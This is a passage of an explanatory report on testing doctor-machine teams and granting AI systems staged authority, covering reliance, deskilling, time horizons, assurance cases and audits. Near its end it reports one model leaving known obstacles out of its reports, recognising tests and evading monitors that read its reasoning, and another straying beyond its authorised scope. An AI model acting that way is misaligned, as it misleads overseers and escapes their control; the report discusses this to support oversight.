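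With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A plain description of what the AI had done helped them reject many more wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. Adding hedges only to the wrong moves helped further, but no real machine could do this, because it would require knowing which moves were wrong. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, people rejected 7 more of every 100 wrong moves than with the description alone, but also 18 more of every 100 right ones.

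This is a harsh test of machine hedging because, on the moves in this study, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at indicating whether it was right. Participants also judged recordings instead of working with the AI. The experiment shows how much damage badly placed hedges can do, but a machine with better confidence estimates might do much better. A hospital can measure how well a machine's confidence estimates predict its accuracy before deciding whether to display them.

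People rely less on hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on its wording, and found rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Ignoring a hedged answer is sensible if it is probably wrong. But if such answers are right 70% of the time and the user alone would be right only 50% of the time, ignoring them lowers the user's accuracy by 20 percentage points. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. A supplier that makes its machine more honest about uncertainty might therefore lose customers.

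Even well-placed warnings are of little use if the operator can't do better than the machine on the cases it flags. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI more when it displayed high confidence, as they should. Their decisions were no better overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Operators may also stop admitting their own doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost never declined to answer, although they were free to. When no money was at stake, the advice nearly doubled their confidence. This is a problem for any hospital that relies on its doctors to refer difficult cases to specialists.

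### Learning from the machine's record

An operator who can't rely on the displayed confidence can still learn from experience how often the machine fails and on which tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and its failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

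The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some caution was reasonable because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But their bids fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, instead of 20, so they hardly distinguished a good tool from a poor one. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust.

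Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a person would find the simple ones easy. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more, but the difference was only just significant, and on a one-sided test. A tester who used only the questionnaire might have predicted a change in behaviour that the bids didn't clearly show.

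### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on a machine for years may become worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. According to Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

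Chance is an unlikely explanation, but this observational study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may have been falling anyway. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the patients left for ordinary colonoscopy would have had fewer. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, wrote only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

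A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The trial measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
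|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. This trial also lacked random assignment, and three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The AI also made no measurable difference to those doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Loss of skill is a possibility that hospitals should monitor, but it hasn't yet been established.

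Even a modest loss would matter where a person is the main safeguard. In the invented example, if the operator corrected only three of the machine's 12 errors instead of six, and still changed nine right answers to wrong ones, the joint score would fall from 85 to 82. Retesting the machine alone would not detect this drop, because its own score would still be 88.

### A test of the operator, the machine and both

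A hospital needs results on comparable cases from the operator alone, the machine alone, and the two together. The Moscow study of brain scans had no results from radiologists working alone, so it couldn't show whether the AI had helped them. Many studies have no results from the machine alone and report only that people did better with AI than without it.

One part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment offers a model for the design. Thirty-three radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays under every condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap seems to have been long enough, because an AI estimate shown in an earlier session no longer pulled their answers towards it. A hospital could proceed as follows:

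1. Collect past cases with the best reference answers available, and record the machine's answer to each.
2. Have half of the operators read the cases alone first and the other half read them with the machine.
3. After at least two weeks, swap the conditions. Operators get the same time and patient information as in normal work.
4. For each case, record the operator's answer, how sure she was, and whether she changed her mind after seeing the machine's answer in a separate set of cases where she answers first.
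5. Report the three accuracies, both kinds of reliance failure, and the harm from the errors that remain.

Tests should use real operators, because simulated ones can be too reliable. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?* describes systems whose designers assumed that people giving feedback are always certain and correct. The systems' performance dropped quickly when real people gave the feedback.

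A good machine makes so few errors that an ordinary sample may not show whether operators catch them. The tester should therefore add past cases that the machine got wrong, rather than invented errors, which operators would spot too easily. Using past cases also ensures that no patient is harmed if an operator follows a wrong answer.

The added errors distort the overall score. Suppose a test has 200 cases that the machine got right and 100 that it got wrong. Operators override 20 of the right answers and correct 50 of the wrong ones. The pair scores 77% and the machine 67%, so the operators seem to add 10 points. In normal work, where the machine is right 88% of the time, the same rates give

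0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.50 ≈ 85%,

so they would subtract about 3. Even that may be too optimistic, because operators who keep seeing errors become more suspicious and may catch more than they would on an ordinary day. The 85% is also uncertain by about 4 points either way, mostly because only 200 cases tested whether operators leave right answers alone. The tester should therefore run a second, larger set with the machine's usual error rate, and use the added errors mainly to learn which kinds operators miss.

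To check whether doctors are losing skill, the hospital can repeat the operator-alone part of the test every year with new cases of similar difficulty. If it introduces the machine in stages and draws lots to decide which doctors get it first, it can compare them with colleagues who are still working without it. A decline unrelated to the machine should show up in both groups.

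## When to let the machine decide alone, and when to take that back

Once a hospital has tested the machine, its doctors, and the two together, it has to decide whether the machine may handle any cases without a doctor. It should grant that authority only for a stated class of cases, under stated conditions and at a required reliability. For example, it might let a program report only clearly normal chest X-rays of adults, taken on either of two scanner models. The same machine can be dependable on one kind of case and poor on another, so a single overall score can't show where to trust it.

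A machine can be much more reliable at some parts of a job than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents finished its staff's research jobs without help. They succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run (in which a model learns from data), 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A manager who knew only the overall rate would trust the agents too much with inference code and too little with monitoring. Even at 79%, about one job in five fails. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

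### How much the required reliability matters

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, also estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR assessed in early 2026, the answer was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's 80% figure as four hours.)

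A machine that fails one time in five is still unfit to work unchecked at most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no figure for 99% success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A rough calculation shows how far the figure might fall. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success, T is the length of the task, H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours, an 80% figure of three hours gives b ≈ 0.83, and one of four hours gives b = 1.

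| Required success | Longest task, if the 80% figure is 3 hours | Longest task, if it is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

Everything below the 80% row is extrapolation and not a sound basis for setting a limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Shortening a half-hour task to a few minutes may therefore do little to make the machine more reliable, and a smooth curve is a poor guide in the range where the 99% figures fall.

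The 16-hour figure is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, so changing the result of one would change the success rate on those five by 20 percentage points.

METR has since added longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and adds that most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports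 that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore weak evidence for giving a machine authority over uncertain tasks, which a computer often can't mark.

Results from real offices are lower still. Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's earlier chart to current models would predict roughly six hours and nine hours, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as shorter in an office. Allowing for a tenfold difference still leaves a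 gap of about three or four times.

The kind of work can matter more than its length. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly.

A machine with a low average success rate can also be reliable enough to decide some tasks alone. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An operator who could recognise the reliable third in advance could hand it over and keep the others. A few repetitions aren't enough to identify those tasks, though. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions in one spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2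 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A machine that answers a question correctly five times out of five could still plausibly fail on it up to 45% of the time.

The required reliability should depend on how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example of a machine that may decline to answer, an error did nine times as much harm as using a doctor's time, so the machine had to be right 89% of the time, assuming the doctor was always right. If an error did 1,000 times as much harm as using the doctor's time, the requirement would be 99.9%, and by the rule of three the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the machine meets it. A comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* makes the same point about software. A 50% success rate is very useful to a developer who reviews each result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company that sends the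 results straight to customers.

### Five stages of authority

A hospital can give a machine authority gradually, and collect at each stage the evidence it needs for the next.

| Stage | What happens to the machine's answer | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system stores it, and the doctors treating the patient don't see it | On live cases, the machine does about as well as the people it would replace, with no pattern of severe errors |
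| Advice | The doctor sees it before deciding | Doctors do better with the advice than without it |
| Action after approval | The machine writes the report and a doctor must sign it | Doctors' changes rarely improve the reports, and doctors catch errors that testers plant |
| Action with sampled review | The machine issues the report and a doctor soon rereads a random sample | The error rate for this class stays below the limit, and so does the rate of severe errors |
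| Action alone | The machine issues the report, and occasional audits look for a decline | Authority lasts only while the audits stay within their limits |

Silent running is the easiest way to find out how well a machine performs on the hospital's own mix of patients. It needs a rule for urgent cases where the machine and the doctor disagree, because nobody should leave a patient with a brain haemorrhage untreated to protect an experiment. A second doctor could look at those cases as soon as the first has signed the report. Silent running can't show how doctors will react to the machine's answers, so the hospital has to test the doctor and machine together, in a separate trial, before the machine's advice becomes routine.

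If doctors sign 98% of the machine's reports unchanged, the machine may be right 98% of the time, or the doctors may have stopped reading. The hospital can check whether doctors still catch mistakes by planting errors in some reports. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of reports and doctors catch 60% of the planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 0.8% of patients get a wrong report. Dropping the approval step would raise that to 2%, or 12 more wrong reports per 1,000, which the hospital can weigh against the doctors' time. If doctors caught only 5% of errors, approval would prevent about one wrong report per 1,000.

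A hospital may have good reason to skip a stage, because the stages aren't ordered from dangerous to safe. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, asserts that machines that work with people in real time need more elaborate safety arguments than machines that act alone, because testers must also allow for everything the person might do. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggested leaving most X-rays to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. For a narrow class of clear cases, going straight from silent running to sampled review could be safer than giving advice that doctors misuse.

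### The assurance case

Someone has to gather this evidence into an argument that others can challenge, which engineers call an assurance case. Tate, in his briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines it as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to use in a specific operating context. He writes that it needs both evidence and an argument. Impressive test scores aren't an assurance case if nobody has explained why they justify letting the machine report X-rays at this hospital.

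Testing can't cover every situation, as IDA also points out, so the argument has to give some reason to expect good results in untested ones. Tate adds that testers can't assume a system's behaviour changes smoothly between the situations they tested, so he wants evidence that the system does the right thing for the right reasons.

A program could learn to mark X-rays from an outpatient clinic as normal because outpatients are usually healthy. It would score well until the clinic started seeing sicker patients. A tester could expose the fault by changing only the clinic's label on the image.

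Here is part of an assurance case for an invented program that issues normal reports for adult chest X-rays:

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It never reports on children or on other scanners | A filter by date of birth and scanner number, which testers have tried to get round | One such report |
| It misses few findings | Results from silent running at this hospital | More errors in an audit than the agreed limit |
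| Its misses do no more harm than radiologists' misses | A doctor grades both sets without knowing who made them | A cluster of severe misses that radiologists would have avoided |
| It responds to the lungs, not the label | Tests with altered labels | Verdicts that change with the label |
| Staff can switch it off and cope | A timed rehearsal | A backlog that delays urgent patients |

A reviewer can start with the last column. Tate cites an engineering standard under which developers write a similar document as they make their decisions, rather than afterwards to justify them, and keep it up to date. He also argues, admittedly without proof, that one case covering safety, security and reliability would be easier to make than three separate ones. That seems right for a machine with authority, since an attacker who can alter an image can cause a missed tumour, just as a badly trained program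 can.

### Clearly normal chest X-rays

The 2024 Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, an early attempt to define such a class, tested a tool for clearing unremarkable chest X-rays. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) gives the numbers needed to calculate how often the tool would have been wrong acting alone.

| | Set to catch 99.9% of remarkable X-rays | Set to catch 98% |
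|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable X-rays it cleared (of 730) | 179 | 385 |
| Remarkable X-rays it wrongly cleared (of 1,231) | about 1 | about 25 |
| Share of its normal reports that were wrong | under 1% | about 6% |
| Share of all X-rays it would report alone | 9% | 21% |

A hospital that chose the 98% setting would more than double the work it handed over, but about one in 17 of the reports the machine marked normal would miss something. That may be acceptable, because many of the missed findings would not have changed the patient's treatment, and the radiologists' own reports had missed 158 of the 1,231. But the hospital should know about the one-in-17 error rate when it chooses, and the figure "98% sensitivity" makes that rate easy to overlook.

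When the researchers set the tool to miss as many X-rays as the radiologists had, its misses were more severe on average, a difference that a count of misses would also have hidden. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the tool does not. He concludes that a machine issuing normal reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. This argument for a stricter limit rests on the harm done, not on the fact that a machine did it.

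All 1,961 X-rays were old ones from four Danish hospitals, and Plesner said that hospitals would need to try one of these settings on new patients before anyone could recommend wide use. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit had already obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Certification allows a hospital to hand over the work, but it doesn't replace the trial that Plesner asked for. The large breast screening trial results published since don't replace it either, because in the MASAI trial a radiologist still read every mammogram.

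### What lawmakers ask for

Governments have begun to write thresholds of their own, and the requirements have little in common.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | How to measure such a driver |
| Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, from January 2026 | Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug | Errors too rare to appear in 250 cases |
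| Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a US bill | Permission from the state and the Food and Drug Administration before an AI may prescribe | How well the AI must perform |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What level is appropriate |

The UK standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, because careful and competent people don't drive drunk or text at the wheel. In an invented example, drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and cause 30% of the deaths. The death rate for everyone else is then 0.70 / 0.98, or about 71% of the overall rate, so a car that was 20% safer than the average driver would fail. A real calculation is harder because nobody records how many miles people drive while tired or distracted. The Act requires ministers to set out the details in a statement of safety principles. It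 also ties each authorisation to particular places and circumstances, and lets the government suspend or withdraw it. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

Utah's rule is the closest to the stages described above, since it moves from approval to independent action one class of drug at a time. If doctors find no harmful error in the first 250 renewals, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%. A mistake that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250. They are a reasonable test for common faults, but the state also needs to review a sample of later renewals to find the rare ones.

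Some researchers would go further and license medical AI as states license doctors. "Software as a Medical Practitioner" (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) raised the idea. The useful features of a doctor's licence include a period of supervised practice, a limited scope and a board that can take the licence away. The exam is the least useful feature. A person who passes a medical exam can nearly always do many simpler things that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a scan belongs to somebody else. It isn't safe to assume the same of a machine, as the gap between OpenAI's 79% and 25% suggests, so its licence would have to list what the machine had been tested on.

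The US defence rule allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input once a person has activated them, provided that they pass testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. The commander then authorises a class of attacks instead of approving each one, and the safety of this depends heavily on how narrow the class is. Far less can go wrong with a weapon that may fire only at incoming missiles near a ship than with one that may attack any armed person in a town.

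### Noticing when the machine gets worse

A machine that was accurate enough to decide alone can become less accurate even if nobody changes its software. In the joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies advise hospitals to monitor for such drift, and to do so more closely when a system acts autonomously or continues to learn.

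Sampled audits are the basic tool. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases a month with an accepted error rate of 1%, and doctors reread a random sample. Before the machine starts, the hospital decides how many errors in the sample will trigger an investigation. The table below shows how two sample sizes perform if the error rate doubles.

| Cases reread each month | Trigger | False alarm in a month when the rate is still 1% | Detection in a month when it has risen to 2% |
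|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 17 errors | 3% | 78% |

With the smaller sample, the hospital will take nearly two months on average to notice that the machine is making about 100 extra errors a month. The larger sample would prevent about 60 of these errors, but the hospital would have to do 500 more rereadings every month for as long as it uses the machine.

Random audits are a very poor way to catch rare, catastrophic errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would turn up in a monthly sample of 500 about once in 20 months. The hospital also needs to look for errors in other ways, such as tracking patients who come back within a week of a normal report, and it needs a rule to stop the machine after a single catastrophic error.

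Some warning signs appear before any error does. If the program has cleared 20% of X-rays every month and then clears 30% of the next 2,000, chance can't explain the jump. Either the patients or the program must have changed. A new scanner, a new referral clinic or an epidemic could cause this. The hospital can detect the jump the same day, before anyone establishes the right answers, and can send the cases back to doctors until it finds the cause.

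Every software update needs a new test, even one that the supplier describes as an improvement. Suppose the old version got 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. If the old version got ten of those 15 right, the update has introduced ten new errors, and a doctor should look at all of them before the new version goes live. The hospital should keep the test cases away from the supplier, who could otherwise train the machine on them. The US defence directive similarly requires further testing of a weapon when its software changes or when it has changed its own behaviour by learning.

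### Taking authority away

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The department called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

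The state let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, so it had moved the company back to an earlier stage instead of banning it. Regulators do much the same to people. In Britain, a tribunal can restrict or suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while the General Medical Council investigates. The doctor might have to work under supervision or stop performing one operation. The accusation that Cruise withheld evidence would have counted against a pilot too, since in aviation people are forgiven honest mistakes only if they report them.

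Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so after one dragged a pedestrian, any of the others might have done the same in a similar crash. Suspending the whole fleet was therefore the equivalent of suspending one taxi driver, rather than every taxi driver in California, most of whom may be perfectly careful. There is also less reason to give a machine the benefit of the doubt during an investigation, because it has no livelihood to lose. Suspending it can still harm the people it was serving, and the harm can be large if the machine was safer than whatever replaces it.

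In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This failing is more basic than a high error rate, because every limit in this section assumes that a machine with authority over one class of cases will leave the rest alone. If it won't, its accuracy within that class is no reason to release it, just as a hospital would not employ a skilled nurse who performed surgery without authorisation. Filters outside the machine, like the one by date of birth, can enforce some limits, but they are much harder to build for an agent that can use a computer freely.

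OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November 2026. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. An operator who gives such a model authority should check the records of what it did instead of relying on its own account, and should audit its ordinary work without warning, because good behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over.

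Withdrawing the machine is a realistic option only if people can take the work back. Suppose the X-ray program reports 21% of a hospital's images and the hospital has cut its radiologists by the same proportion. Switching the program off would leave the remaining radiologists with 100 images for every 79 they can read. Managers facing that backlog will be tempted to explain away a bad audit. The hospital should keep enough trained readers to cover the work, or a contract with another hospital, and rehearse the handover at least once a year.

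Restoring authority should take evidence too. The supplier has to show what went wrong, and the corrected machine has to pass a test on new cases like the one it failed. It should then return at an earlier stage. The hospital should not restart the machine just because a month has passed without errors, since the machine was switched off during that time.

### A decision checklist

The person responsible should be able to answer every question in writing before the machine decides its first case alone.

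| | Question | Do not grant authority if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which cases may the machine decide, and which are excluded? | The boundary depends only on the machine's good behaviour |
| 2 | Who or what would decide these cases otherwise? | The test used a different comparator |
| 3 | How much harm does each kind of error do, and what reliability follows from that? | Nobody set the figures before seeing the results |
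| 4 | Where does the reference answer come from? | The machine is scored only on agreeing with experts who may share its mistakes |
| 5 | How many cases support the claim, and what is the upper limit on severe errors? | That limit is above the agreed rate |
| 6 | Which group of patients does the machine serve worst? | Nobody has looked, or the result for that group is unacceptable |
| 7 | Does the machine hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong? | Its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and every case goes to it |
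| 8 | Would a doctor's approval catch more errors than it adds? | Approval still prevents serious harm at a reasonable cost |
| 9 | Who answers for the machine's decisions? | That person lacks the time, records or power to stop it |
| 10 | How many cases will doctors audit, and what result ends the authority? | The limit is still open to negotiation after a bad month |
| 11 | What happens after an update, a new scanner or a change in patients? | The machine keeps its authority without a new test |
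| 12 | Who takes over when the machine is off, and when did they last rehearse it? | Nobody could do the work tomorrow |
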